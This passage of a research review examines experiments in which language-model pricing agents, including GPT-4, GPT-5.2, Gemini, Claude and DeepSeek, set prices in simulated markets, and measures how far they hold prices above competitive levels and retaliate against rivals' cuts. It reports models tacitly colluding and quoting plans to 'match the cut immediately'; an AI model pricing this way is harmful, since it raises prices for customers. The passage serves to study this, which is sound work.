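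They used three sentences about avoiding price wars, taken from the plans of P1 sellers. They implanted each one in all 42 runs, for both sellers, at each period from 2 to 13, which gave 3,024 new prices. In a second experiment they used four sentences about undercutting the competitor, which gave 4,032. The table shows the average change in price:

| Implanted plan | All runs | P1 runs | P2 runs |
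|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |
| Difference between the two | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.083 |

Each overall effect is about 4 per cent of the monopoly markup of 0.925. Fish and colleagues put the figure at about 5 per cent. The effects are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the Nash and monopoly prices, but they come from changing one seller's notes once.

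Erasing a seller's old notes might change its price whatever the new sentence was, and no version used a neutral sentence. Both experiments erased the same notes at the same points, so the difference between their results is more informative than either result alone. That difference is similar under P1 and P2. The original prices fell between the two results, closer to the price-war result under P1 and closer to the undercutting result under P2. This supports the researchers' view that P1 made sellers more inclined to avoid price wars, even when their plans didn't mention price wars.

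The experiment shows that GPT-4 acted on its notes, which is useful to know because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reaches its answer. It is less clear that fear of a price war raised prices, because the implanted sentences also contained instructions. One begins "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". A model that follows this plan would keep its price up even if the plan gave a different reason.

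The experiment also measured only the next price, and only during the first 13 periods. It did not test whether the same worries held prices up in periods 251 to 300, the periods used for the main results. The thousands of new prices all come from the same 42 runs, so the very small p-values (p < 0.0001 for both overall effects) overstate how certain the results are.

### Forcing a price cut

The regression and the notes don't show how a rival would respond to a large price cut that no seller has tried. Calvano and colleagues answered this question for Q-learning programs by forcing one to cut its price. The same test is harder with a language model because its replies vary randomly, so a rival could lower its price after the cut by chance alone.

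Tran and Yu copied a running market, including both sellers' price histories and notes. In the copy, they lowered one seller's price for a single period, while the original market continued without the cut. Both versions used the same random draws, so the models should give the same replies until the forced cut changes what they see. They then compared the other seller's prices in the two versions.

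For example, suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the experimenter forces one of them down to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has fully matched the cut, and its response is 1.0 per unit of the cut. If it charges 1.81 in both, its response is 0.

As a check, Tran and Yu also copied markets without forcing a change, using a different game in which models trade an asset. The original and the copy gave identical replies in 94 to 98 per cent of cases when the researchers ran the model themselves, and in 23 to 45 per cent when they used OpenAI's service, which reproduces random draws only approximately. The mismatches make the results for OpenAI's commercial models less precise but shouldn't bias them.

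The researchers forced a seller in the pricing market to cut its price for one period, either to its best response, which is the most profitable price for that period, or by 10 per cent. They looked for a response clearly above the best-response baseline and evidence that the cut was unprofitable.

Tran and Yu first confirmed that the test could detect sellers known to punish price cuts. Q-learning programs lowered their prices by 1.30 times the forced cut. Tran and Yu also instructed a language model, Qwen3-8B, to hold the monopoly price and respond to a cut by charging the Nash price for one period. It lowered its price by 1.72 times the cut, and the seller that had cut its price lost more than two periods' worth of Nash profit.

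### Which models respond by more than a best response?

Tran and Yu tested six downloadable models with a short prompt that showed the last 30 periods and the seller's own note. They tested two more downloadable models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 under the Fish protocol with text P1. The last column of the table shows the same model's response when they told it to maximise only the current period's profit, which removes any reason to punish. The margins are 95 per cent intervals, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

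| Model | Forced cut | Response per unit of cut | Response with current-profit goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 1.01 ± 0.11 | 0.45 ± 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | To best response | 0.51 ± 0.10 | 0.48 ± 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10% | 0.42 ± 0.13 | – |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | To best response | 0.25 ± 0.11 | 0.33 ± 0.13 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10% | 0.23 ± 0.10 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B | To best response | 0.17 ± 0.10 | 0.05 ± 0.08 |
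| Qwen3-8B | To best response | 0.09 ± 0.06 | 0.12 ± 0.04 |
| Phi-4 | To best response | 0.03 ± 0.04 | 0.04 ± 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | To best response | 0.02 ± 0.06 | 0.05 ± 0.04 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 10% | 0.02 ± 0.12 | – |

When a rival cut its price, most of the models lowered their own by less than a best response would, and several hardly reacted. Qwen3-8B without reasoning charged far more than the monopoly price. When one seller was forced down to its best response, it gained almost four times the one-period Nash profit over the next few periods, while its rival's price barely moved.

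Qwen3-32B is the hardest case to interpret. Its response of 0.51 is above the baseline, but it responded almost as strongly when only current profit counted, so this is unlikely to be punishment. A habit of copying the rival's price could explain both results. In a separate test, Tran and Yu gave the model a rival that always charged the monopoly price. Undercutting it at 1.66 was most profitable, but in many runs Qwen3-32B matched the rival's price.

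This model's results also show that sellers can charge high prices without punishing price cuts. Its average price was close to the monopoly level, yet forcing one seller to cut its price by 10 per cent raised that seller's profit over the following periods by 0.45 times the Nash profit for one period. Either seller could have earned more by undercutting the other.

The tests of the downloadable models could detect a response between 0.10 and 0.32 above the baseline in four cases out of five. They would probably have detected a full match, but could have missed a response only slightly stronger than a best response.

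The researchers also forced price rises to test whether sellers respond only to undercutting or to any price change. Q-learning programs lowered their prices after a rise as well as after a cut, which agrees with the results of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. None of the five language models in this comparison did so. Qwen3-32B followed a cut by 0.43 and a rise by 0.12, and the other four hardly followed either.

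### GPT-5.2 when prices are high

GPT-5.2 was the only model that followed a rival's price cut by much more than a best response, and it did so only when future profit counted. Tran and Yu ran eight markets of 100 periods each with its reasoning set to "high", and forced three 10 per cent cuts in each. On average, the rival matched the full cut one period later, whereas a best response at the same prices would have matched 37 per cent of it. If each run counts as a single observation, the lower end of the interval for the rival's average response is 77 per cent of the cut, about twice the best response.

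Over the following periods, the rival's price only partly recovered, staying lower by 0.49 to 0.83 of the original cut. When the researchers told the model to maximise only current profit, the rival lowered its price by 0.45 of the original cut for one period and then almost completely returned to its earlier price.

These averages combine very different markets. Both sellers settled at a price not far below the monopoly price in only two of the eight, at about 1.81 in one and 1.87 in the other. Tran and Yu rebuilt the final state of those two markets and forced six more price cuts in each. The rival matched the cuts in full, with responses of 0.99 and 1.01. In the market at 1.81, both sellers returned to the old price one period later in five of the six tests.

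The demand formula shows why a price cut is unprofitable if the rival matches it. When both sellers charge 1.81, each earns 32.8 per period. A seller that cuts to 1.63 while its rival stays at 1.81 earns 36.7, a gain of 3.9. If the rival matches the cut in the next period and the first seller returns to 1.81, the first seller earns 23.0, a loss of 9.8. If the first seller stays at 1.63, both earn 28.3 per period from then on, 4.5 less than they earned at 1.81.

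Matching is nevertheless a mild punishment. When a rival charges 1.63, the most profitable price for the current period is 1.54, so a seller that matches at 1.63 still charges more than its best response. The GPT-5.2 seller cuts its price by more than the baseline because it starts from a higher price. It goes from 1.81 to 1.63, a drop of 0.18, while a seller that was already charging its best response would go from 1.62 to 1.54, a drop of 0.08.

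A further test suggests that the matching depended on concern for future profit. Tran and Yu rebuilt the market at 1.81 with the same price history and notes, but told the sellers to maximise only current profit. After four forced cuts, the rival followed by 0.40 on average, close to the 0.43 expected from a best response. The notes still contained a plan to match price cuts, but the model no longer followed it fully.

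The seller that cut its price lost money in these tests, but the loss is weaker evidence of punishment than it seems. In the two rebuilt markets, a cut reduced the seller's profit by 0.28 and 0.41 of a period's Nash profit. The loss was similar, at 0.29, in the version with the current-profit goal, where the rival only best-responded. A forced cut also changes how the seller itself prices afterward, which affects its later profits along with the rival's pricing. Tran and Yu therefore rely on the size of the rival's response.

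GPT-5.2's written plans and replies also fit its behaviour. Nine of the 16 final PLANS files contained a rule to match a lower price, at least within some range. One included the instruction to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". The model mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its replies, compared with 2 per cent when only current profit counted. Such statements alone don't show that a model punishes price cuts. Qwen3-8B with reasoning mentioned price wars or retaliation in about 15 per cent of its replies, but its response to cuts was no stronger than a best response.

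A matching rule can also sustain a price that is bad for both sellers. In another GPT-5.2 market, the sellers settled at about 2.56, where they earned 61 per cent of the Nash profit. Both planned to respond to price cuts there too.

The evidence for punishment at high prices comes from just two markets, which the researchers chose after seeing their prices. The test with the current-profit goal used only one of them. Tran and Yu also note that they can't separate the model's effect from that of its notes, because they tested GPT-5.2 only with the PLANS and INSIGHTS files.

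### Undercuts that nobody forced

Tran and Yu did not test any model from Anthropic or Google. For those companies, the closest evidence comes from Lee, who counted what sellers did after a rival undercut them in the ordinary course of a run. A "fresh undercut" is the first period in which a rival charges at least a cent less than the seller. Lee then checked whether the seller lowered its own price in the next period:

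| Model | Cut after a fresh undercut, periods 2–30 | Cut after a fresh undercut, periods 31–200 | Fresh undercuts, periods 31–200 | Any price change, periods 31–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 51% | 22% | 477 | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 18% | 228 | 3% |
| DeepSeek | 63% | 31% | 1,061 | 27% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23% | 30% | 1,832 | 23% |

In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to about half of new undercuts. After that, they did not respond to about four out of five in the next period, even though their markets were the most profitable. Lee describes this as a refusal to retaliate once the market has settled.

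The last column suggests that Gemini and Claude sometimes responded to their rivals. After period 30, Claude sellers changed their price in 3 per cent of all periods, but lowered it after 18 per cent of fresh undercuts. For DeepSeek, the two figures are so close that an undercut may have made little difference.

Many of these undercuts may also have been too small to be worth answering. If four sellers charge 1.91 and one cuts its price by a cent, its profit rises by about 2 per cent and each rival's falls by less than 1 per cent. Lee doesn't report responses separately for large and small undercuts, so the low percentages don't show how a Claude or Gemini seller would respond to a rival's 10 per cent cut.

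Lee also reports how often a seller "matched" an undercut, meaning that its next price was within two cents of the rival's. After period 30, Claude matched in 59 per cent of cases but lowered its price in only 18 per cent. Most of these matches must therefore have happened without a price cut. A seller undercut by one cent is already within two cents of its rival's price, so it can "match" by leaving its own price unchanged.

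The counts come from all of Lee's markets, including those that mixed models, so they cover a model's responses to other models as well as to copies of itself. The sellers also chose when to undercut, perhaps while prices were already changing, so these undercuts lack the exact comparison that a forced cut has.

### What the tests could have missed

Nobody has tested GPT-4, the model behind the original result, with forced deviations, so the evidence that it punishes price cuts is limited to a small regression coefficient and the effects of changing its notes. GPT-5.2's behaviour can't show how GPT-4 would respond, because GPT-5.2 is a much newer model that reasons at length before it sets a price.

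Training can also produce sellers that punish price cuts. Tran and Yu trained small language models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for profit. After training against a rival that often undercut them, pairs of copies held high prices and made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable in four of nine cases. Copies trained against a rival that matched their prices charged just as much but ignored cuts.

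All the forced cuts lasted one period, and the researchers followed the rival for only a few periods afterwards. A single low price might look like an experiment or a mistake, so a rival could reasonably wait to see whether it happens again. These tests therefore can't distinguish a seller that never punishes from one that ignores the first cut but starts a price war after the third.

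## How far do repeats agree, and which details of the setup matter?

Two research groups have run GPT-5.2 under the Fish protocol, and their numerical results differ much less than their conclusions suggest. Fish and colleagues concluded that the model still colludes, in their broad sense of the word. Tran and Yu concluded that it rarely reaches cartel-like prices and that its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level.

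### GPT-5.2, run twice

Both groups used instruction text P1 and set the model's reasoning to "high". Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times in February 2026, seven times at each currency scale, for the usual 300 periods each. Tran and Yu ran it eight times, only at the smallest scale, for 100 periods each. Tran and Yu publish price indices and profits relative to the Nash profit, which the table converts to Fish and colleagues' units.

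| | 21 runs of 300 periods | 8 runs of 100 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Periods averaged | 251–300 | 51–100 |
| Average price | 1.79 | 2.03 |
| Median price | 1.72 | 1.99 |
| Price index | 0.70 | 1.23 |
| Average profit | 27.19 | 25.3 |
| Profit relative to Nash | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| Profit index | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Tran and Yu's eight shorter runs gave an average profit of 1.14, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.87 to 1.41. That interval includes both 1, which would mean no gain over competition, and the 1.22 that Fish and colleagues found. Fish and colleagues give no interval, but if their 21 runs varied as much as Tran and Yu's, it would extend about 0.15 either side of their average, and profit would be clearly above the Nash level. Two groups measuring the same behaviour with these numbers of runs would get averages at least this far apart about half the time. The papers therefore disagree about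 profit mostly because one has eight runs and the other has 21.

The groups also count different things. Fish and colleagues ask whether the average price and profit exceed the Nash level. Tran and Yu call a run cartel-like only if both prices stayed within two cents of each other, and of their final level, for at least the last 70 periods, without exceeding the monopoly price. Their eight runs look like this:

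| Run | Average price, periods 51–100 | The two prices, last 10 periods | Profit relative to Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.11 | 1.72 and 1.68 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.63 and 1.65 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 2.56 and 2.56 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 1.81 | 1.81 and 1.81 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 1.57 and 1.57 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 2.23 | 1.79 and 2.65 | 1.29 |
| 7 | 2.52 | 2.25 and 2.40 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1.87 | 1.87 and 1.87 | 1.50 |

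Only runs 4 and 8 are cartel-like by Tran and Yu's rule. But the average price was above the Nash price in all eight runs, and in six the sellers earned more than the Nash profit. Run 6 shows why a stricter rule is useful. Its average profit looks high, but at the prices of the last ten periods one seller would earn about 54 and the other, which was charging too much, would earn less than 4.

The averages in Fish and colleagues' paper probably also include runs like these. Fish and colleagues describe the price as about halfway between the benchmarks, which fits the median of 1.72 better than the average of 1.79. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5, far more than the actual average of 27.19. The median profit, 29.19, was also higher than the average. A few runs with very high prices and poor profits would explain all of this.

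Prices were higher in the shorter runs, probably partly because of their length. GPT-5.2 opened high and lowered its prices slowly, and Tran and Yu report that prices in runs 1 and 7 were still falling when the runs ended. The average price index across the eight runs fell from 1.23 over periods 51 to 100 to 1.08 over the last ten, so the gap to 0.70 was already narrowing. Chance or the currency scale could account for the rest of the gap.

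### The same protocol with other models

Researchers have run the standard duopoly with text P1 and something close to the Fish protocol on several more models. Bichler and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, Garra tested DeepSeek, and Tran and Yu tested the three smaller models. A dash means there is no published figure.

| Model | Runs | Price index | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 3.89 | −1.34 |
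| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | About 1 | – |
| GPT-5.2, 300 periods | 21 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, smallest currency scale | 7 | 0.57 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The two gpt-oss models priced near the Nash level. The smaller model's index of 0.13 corresponds to a price of 1.53, six cents above the Nash price, and the margin of 0.03 is small enough to show that the difference is real. These runs lasted at most 150 periods, but longer runs would have to push prices up to bring them into line with GPT-5.2's. The same researchers ran all three OpenAI models with the same text, so the difference in price is most likely due to the models. It is less clear that GPT-5.2 earned more, because its profit index in Tran and Yu's runs was 0.27 with a margin of 0.53, a range that easily includes the gpt-oss figures.

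The Qwen3-8B results suggest that models should be screened before they are included. Tran and Yu first tested gpt-oss-20b against a rival that always charged the monopoly price, and it found the most profitable response. They didn't run that test on Qwen3-8B, which set an average price of about 3.23 and earned far less than the Nash profit.

### What Garra's rerun reproduced

Garra's repeat is the closest copy of the original experiment. It kept the prompts, the notes and the table of past prices, and had 21 runs of 300 periods for each instruction text. The only change was using DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of GPT-4.

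With DeepSeek, P1 again led to higher prices than P2 (p = 0.00006) and to higher profits, but prices were lower than with GPT-4. Under P1, 16 of the 21 runs ended above the Nash price and only one above the monopoly price. Under P2, only six runs ended above the Nash price, and the average price was below it. With GPT-4, the average P2 price had been about halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The DeepSeek runs therefore reproduced the effect of the wording, but not the finding that prices exceed the competitive level under both texts.

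At the smallest currency scale, the average P2 price was 1.40. Two sellers who both charge 1.40 earn about 19 each, 14 per cent less than at the Nash price, and either could earn more by raising its price alone. The P2 sellers were pricing below the competitive level, perhaps because the text includes a reminder that lower prices increase sales but omits that each sale then earns less.

Even the effect of the wording doesn't appear in every model. Tran and Yu ran gpt-oss-20b with both P1 and P2 and got price indices of 0.13 and 0.10, a difference that chance could explain. A model that already prices near the competitive level under P1 has little room to lower its prices under P2.

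The evidence on how sellers respond to each other held up less well. GPT-4 had followed its rival's last price more closely under P1 than under P2. Garra ran the same regression on the DeepSeek prices and found the reverse:

| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: effect of rival's last price | 0.103 | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1: effect of rival's last price | 0.077 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4: effect of own last price | 0.484 | 0.280 |
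| DeepSeek-V3.1: effect of own last price | 0.919 | 0.829 |

DeepSeek's prices settled sooner than GPT-4's, so they moved less from period 101 onward, the span the regression covers. That could distort the comparison. Even so, the evidence for a stronger response under the prompt text with higher prices now comes from only one model.

DeepSeek also wrote about price wars much more than GPT-4 did, with 1,610 sentences in 42 runs against GPT-4's 239. Garra's percentages imply that about 53 per cent of DeepSeek's sentences were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, compared with 92 per cent of GPT-4's. However, Garra used a different program to compare meanings. In both experiments, the sentences about avoiding price wars came mostly from P1 runs.

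### When the currency changes

In theory, the currency unit can't affect the price index. If the cost, the prices and the customers' valuations all rise tenfold, every equilibrium, competitive or collusive, keeps the same index value. If the index does change with the unit, that suggests the sellers are following some habit about numbers.

Tran and Yu tested this with their own shorter prompt on six downloadable models, one of them both with and without reasoning. The table shows the price index at unit costs of $1 and $10, with 95 per cent margins of error.

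| Model | Cost of $1 | Cost of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 ± 0.49 | 1.87 ± 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 ± 0.32 | 0.98 ± 0.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 ± 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.13 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 ± 0.32 | −0.09 ± 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.75 ± 0.24 | 0.09 ± 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.50 ± 0.15 | 0.31 ± 0.11 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.26 ± 0.30 | −0.19 ± 0.19 |

The index changed by more than chance would explain in six of the seven cases, the exception being Qwen3-4B. Phi-4 and Mistral 7B would appear to collude successfully if the product cost $1, but to compete if it cost $10.

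Three of the models (Qwen3-32B, Phi-4 and Mistral 7B) charged between $1.80 and $1.91 for the one-dollar product, and between $14.30 and $15.90 for the ten-dollar one. The reason may be that an 80 or 90 per cent markup looks less odd when it amounts to less than a dollar. A price of $15 is 50 per cent above cost, which may simply look like a normal markup on a ten-dollar product, and it happens to be close to the Nash price of $14.73.

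The clearest example of this is a small model that Tran and Yu trained to maximize profit, which learned to charge its cost plus 50 cents. The resulting price is almost exactly the Nash price when the cost is $1, but far below it when the cost is $10 and the model charges $10.50.

Under the Fish protocol, the effect looks weaker and its direction varies. With gpt-oss-20b, the price index rose from 0.13 to 0.24 when prices were ten times as large. Garra found no significant difference between the three scales and ran later experiments only at the smallest. But with seven runs per scale and text, such a test could detect only large effects. All seven P1 runs at the smallest scale ended above the Nash price, compared with nine of the 14 at the two larger scales. If scale made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about one time in ten.

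With a single price scale, researchers can't distinguish a model's preference for high prices from a preference for certain numbers. Using three scales, as the Fish protocol does, helps separate the two but also adds to the differences between runs.

### Reasoning and added instructions

Comparisons between different models leave it unclear whether reasoning raises or lowers prices. Tran and Yu ran Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning, using their own prompt. Without reasoning, it charged about 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price, and earned 11 per cent less than the Nash profit. With reasoning, it charged about 1.70 and earned 31 per cent more than the Nash profit. Customers paid less and sellers earned more because the prices without reasoning were high enough to hurt both. The runs with reasoning were shorter, at 60 periods instead of 100, but that is unlikely to account for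 such a large difference.

More reasoning had little effect on the prices set by gpt-oss-20b, which were already near the competitive level. Its price index was 0.13 at the default reasoning setting and 0.11 at the highest. This evidence suggests that reasoning helps a model that misprices badly, and there is no sign that it leads sellers towards the monopoly price.

The prompt also mattered for Qwen3-8B, whose price index without reasoning was 1.86 under Tran and Yu's prompt and 3.89 when they used the Fish prompt. One possible reason is that the Fish prompt states the most any customer would pay, while Tran and Yu's own prompt gives no such limit. They drew the limit at random between 2.89 and 4.81 for each run. A weak model may treat it as a target, much as some of Lee's sellers opened at or above the middle of the permitted range. But the two prompts differ in many other ways, including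 the length of the price history.

Researchers have also added explicit warnings, with very different results. Garra told the DeepSeek sellers that the market was being monitored. Under P1, the price index fell from 0.57 to 0.24, but six of seven runs still ended above the Nash price. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how, and prices fell to between 1.03 and 1.05. At 1.04, each seller earns about 2, less than a tenth of what it would earn at the Nash price. In the position paper on reasoning agents, a similar instruction left GPT-5.4 at the Nash price and made a small DeepSeek model charge more.

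These results show that an instruction about collusion can change prices substantially, but its effect on one model poorly predicts its effect on another. A seller that cuts its price to cost has misunderstood the instruction, because the competitive price in this market is 47 cents above cost.

### What the seller sees

The reruns above mostly change the model and keep the setup. Bichler and colleagues instead varied the setup, using Gemini 3 Flash at a temperature of 0.7 throughout. They began with the Fish protocol with text P1, changed only by merging PLANS and INSIGHTS into a single file. In this version, prices in the standard duopoly were close to the monopoly level.

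They also designed a very different setup of their own to save money. The software consults the model only once every 50 periods. The model returns a probability for each of 21 possible prices, and the software draws a price from these probabilities each period until the next consultation. The model doesn't see the rival's prices. Instead of a period-by-period table, it receives a summary with one row for each price it has charged, showing how many times it charged that price, the average sales and profit, and whether profit at that price has been rising or falling.

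To find out which of these differences matter, Bichler and colleagues changed the Fish-style setup piece by piece and ran each version five times. The index is based on the final third of each run.

| Change to the Fish-style setup | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 |
| Choose from 21 listed prices | Still about 1 |
| Give a probability for each of the 21 prices | Still about 1 |
| Show a shorter period-by-period history | No lower |
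| Hide the rival's price | About half |
| Replace the history with a summary | About half |
| Hide the rival's price and summarise the history | Lower still |
| Full alternative setup | 0.13 |

The form of the answer made almost no difference. The two changes that lowered prices on their own were replacing the period-by-period table with a summary sorted by price and hiding the rival's price. Both limit what a seller can learn about its rival. If a seller cuts its price in period 40 and the rival follows in period 41, the table shows the order of the two cuts. The summary loses that order, even if it includes the rival's average price. When the rival's price is hidden, the seller sees only its own sales and profit, so a rival's reaction looks like a change in demand.

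The models' notes changed in the same way. Bichler and colleagues searched them for phrases about the rival, such as avoiding a price war or holding a high price for the other seller to follow. A seller that doesn't consider its rival has no reason to pass up a profitable price cut. With the full table and visible rival prices, 96 to 99 per cent of the notes contained at least one such phrase, whether the model returned a price or a set of probabilities, compared with 3 to 6 per cent with summaries and hidden prices.

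The shorter table didn't lower prices, which shows that a seller doesn't need much information to price high. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Lee's study and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Lee and Park's also earned high profits with a short price history.

All these versions used the same instruction text, P1, which had led GPT-4 to near-monopoly profits. The same text also produced a price index of 0.13, which corresponds to a price of about 1.53. Under the Fish-style setup, high prices reduced the total value shared by buyers and sellers to 12.9 per cent below its level at the Nash price, compared with 0.8 per cent below under the full alternative.

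The sizes of the individual effects are uncertain. Each version was run only five times, and Bichler and colleagues warn that results varied widely in the versions with hidden prices or summaries. The last step, from the combined version to the full setup, adds both the probabilities and the 50-period interval, so the table doesn't separate their effects. Hiding prices also can't be relied on to bring prices down, since its effect can differ when sellers have different setups.

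### When the cheaper seller takes every customer

Bichler and colleagues also tried the Fish-style setup in a market with identical products, where the cheaper seller takes all 1,000 customers and sellers with equal prices split them. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, and no customer will pay more than 0.36.

Competition should drive prices almost down to cost here. The 21 possible prices are 0.013 apart. If both sellers price two steps above cost, each earns a margin of two steps on half the customers. Undercutting by one step would earn a margin of one step on all the customers, which gives the same profit. At three steps above cost, undercutting raises profit, so the competitive range for two sellers ends at two steps above cost, or 0.126.

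Two Fish-style Gemini sellers kept prices far above the competitive level. In five runs of 300 periods, customers kept only about 15 per cent of the value they and the sellers could share, which implies an average market price of about 0.32. At that price, each seller earns 110 per period, but a seller that cut its price slightly would earn almost 220. The sellers passed up this gain of almost 100 per cent, which is much larger than the 22 per cent gain from the best cut from the monopoly price in the standard duopoly.

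With the same model and market but the alternative setup, prices instead fell quickly to the lowest steps of the grid, and customers kept about 95 per cent of the value. This happened in ten runs of 2,000 periods with the 50-period version, and in ten more with a version that consulted the model every 25 periods and gave it a neutral instruction in place of P1.

A single run with a second model provides some support. In that run, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with medium reasoning, took turns undercutting each other and restoring a high price. The market price averaged 0.29 over the last 100 periods.

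In the identical-goods market, high prices are easier to reach because the prompt tells the sellers the price above which no customer would buy, which is also the monopoly price. Two sellers who both start near this limit are already close to the best joint outcome and only have to avoid cutting their prices. In the original Fish protocol, the stated limit is far above the monopoly price, so sellers have to find the monopoly price themselves.

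A program can set high prices in this market without thinking strategically. Bichler and colleagues tested seven older learning programs, and one of them, UCB, stayed near the maximum price when it faced a copy of itself. UCB learns only from its own profits and doesn't use the rival's price. Most of the others ended near the competitive range.

### Model, setup, length or chance?

Changing either the model or the setup can change the price index a lot. Gemini 3 Flash's index went from about 1 to 0.13 when only the setup changed. Under nearly the same setup and with the same text, gpt-oss-20b had an index of 0.13 and Gemini had one of about 1. So a claim like "language models price near the monopoly level" must specify both the model and the setup to be checkable.

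How the two combine is less clear. The piece-by-piece changes used only one model, and hiding the rival's price can't halve the index of a model already near the Nash price. Hiding it might matter even more for GPT-5.2 than it did for Gemini, because GPT-5.2 followed its rival's cuts closely and couldn't follow a cut it didn't see.

The number of periods is the most likely reason for the higher prices in Tran and Yu's GPT-5.2 runs. It could also have contributed to all the high prices in these reruns. As far as the published results show, no rerun of the standard duopoly lasted more than 300 periods, and Keystone's o3-mini sellers needed 500 to 700 to reach the competitive price. But the number of periods can't explain why gpt-oss-20b was near the Nash price after 150 periods while GPT-5.2 was well above it after 300.

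Tran and Yu ran three of their experiments twice, changing only the random draws, which gives some idea of how much results vary by chance. The price index of Mistral 7B went from 0.75 to 0.82, and that of Qwen3-8B with reasoning from 0.50 to 0.48. But when Qwen3-8B had to maximise only current profit, the index fell from 0.69 to 0.39, with 20 runs in each experiment. A gap of 0.3 between two studies of that size is therefore weak evidence that the models' behaviour differed, and with five or eight runs even larger gaps can arise by chance.

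## What happens when the sellers are not alike?

Rival firms may buy pricing software from different companies, write different instructions for it and give it different data, but in most of the experiments every seller has the same model and setup. That similarity could help keep prices high, since copies of one model may settle on a price more easily than different models would.

### Different instructions and different products

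In early 2024, Fish and colleagues ran GPT-4 duopolies in which one seller had instruction text P1 and the other had P2. Both sellers charged more than the Nash price and earned more than the Nash profit. The P1 seller charged more than the P2 seller (p < 0.05) but earned less (p < 0.0001). P1 sellers also charged less against a P2 seller than against another P1 seller (p < 0.001), so their prices depended on the rival as well as on their own instructions.

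The demand formula explains why the P2 seller earned more. When sellers have the same cost and quality, each one's profit in a given period is proportional to

$$(p-1)\,e^{-p/0.25}$$

where $p$ is its own price. Above a price of 1.25, this expression falls as the price rises. If two sellers both charge more than 1.25, the cheaper one therefore earns more, however many other sellers there are. At prices of 1.75 and 1.65, for example, the two sellers in a duopoly earn 26.2 and 33.9. Both amounts are above the Nash profit of 22.3, so the seller with the higher price still gains from the high prices, but less than its rival does.

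In another experiment, Fish and colleagues raised the quality of one product from 2 to 2.75 and ran the market 12 times with each text. Both sellers again charged and earned more than the competitive level. The seller of the better product charged and earned more than the other, as it would under competition. By the demand formula, the Nash prices are about 1.34 for the lower-quality product and 1.86 for the better one, with profits of about 9 and 60.

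A joint owner of these two products would charge about 2.38 for each, and the weaker product would then earn only about 5, less than it earns under competition. Both sellers can gain only if they find a different pair of prices, with the weaker product cheaper. GPT-4 did this without knowing the demand formula. P1 again led to higher prices than P2, though with 12 runs per text the evidence is weak (p < 0.10).

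### Mixing models from four companies

Lee's four-seller markets are the largest test of mixed models. Six kinds of market had two sellers with one model and two with another, and a seventh had one seller with each of the four models. Each of the seven kinds ran 20 times. The profit index averaged 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in the single-model ones, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38).

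The markets vary widely around the overall average. In the table, "separate" means the average price in the single-model markets for the models in the mix, calculated from Lee's published averages.

| Models in the market | Profit index, mixed | Profit index, separate | Average price, mixed | Average price, separate | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 2.10 | 20 of 20 |
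| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemini and GPT-5-nano | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 2.46 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 1.71 | 16 of 20 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 2.08 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude and GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.27 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2.07 | 2 of 20 |

Lee concludes that a market becomes more collusive when it contains Gemini, and less so when it contains Claude without Gemini. Lee's explanation is that Gemini has the highest opening price, and that Gemini and Claude both largely stop reacting to rivals after about 30 periods, so the market tends to stay at the price it has reached by then. No experiment changed a model's opening price, so this explanation is untested. Opening prices can't fully explain the result, because DeepSeek opened higher than Claude on average and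 its markets still ended lower.

With seven comparisons, one or two may look significant by chance. Lee therefore applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. The main test reshuffles runs at random between the mixed and single-model markets. Three of the seven differences were significant on this test before the correction, and none was afterwards. Lee reports that the drop in the four-model market is still significant after correction on a second test, which compares how the runs rank (p = 0.049). The gain in the Gemini and Claude market should be too, since its uncorrected p-value on that test was lower (0.003 against 0.007). The result for the Gemini and GPT-5-nano market is the least reliable of the seven, because the market's profit index was 0.05 in the first ten runs and 0.65 in the next ten.

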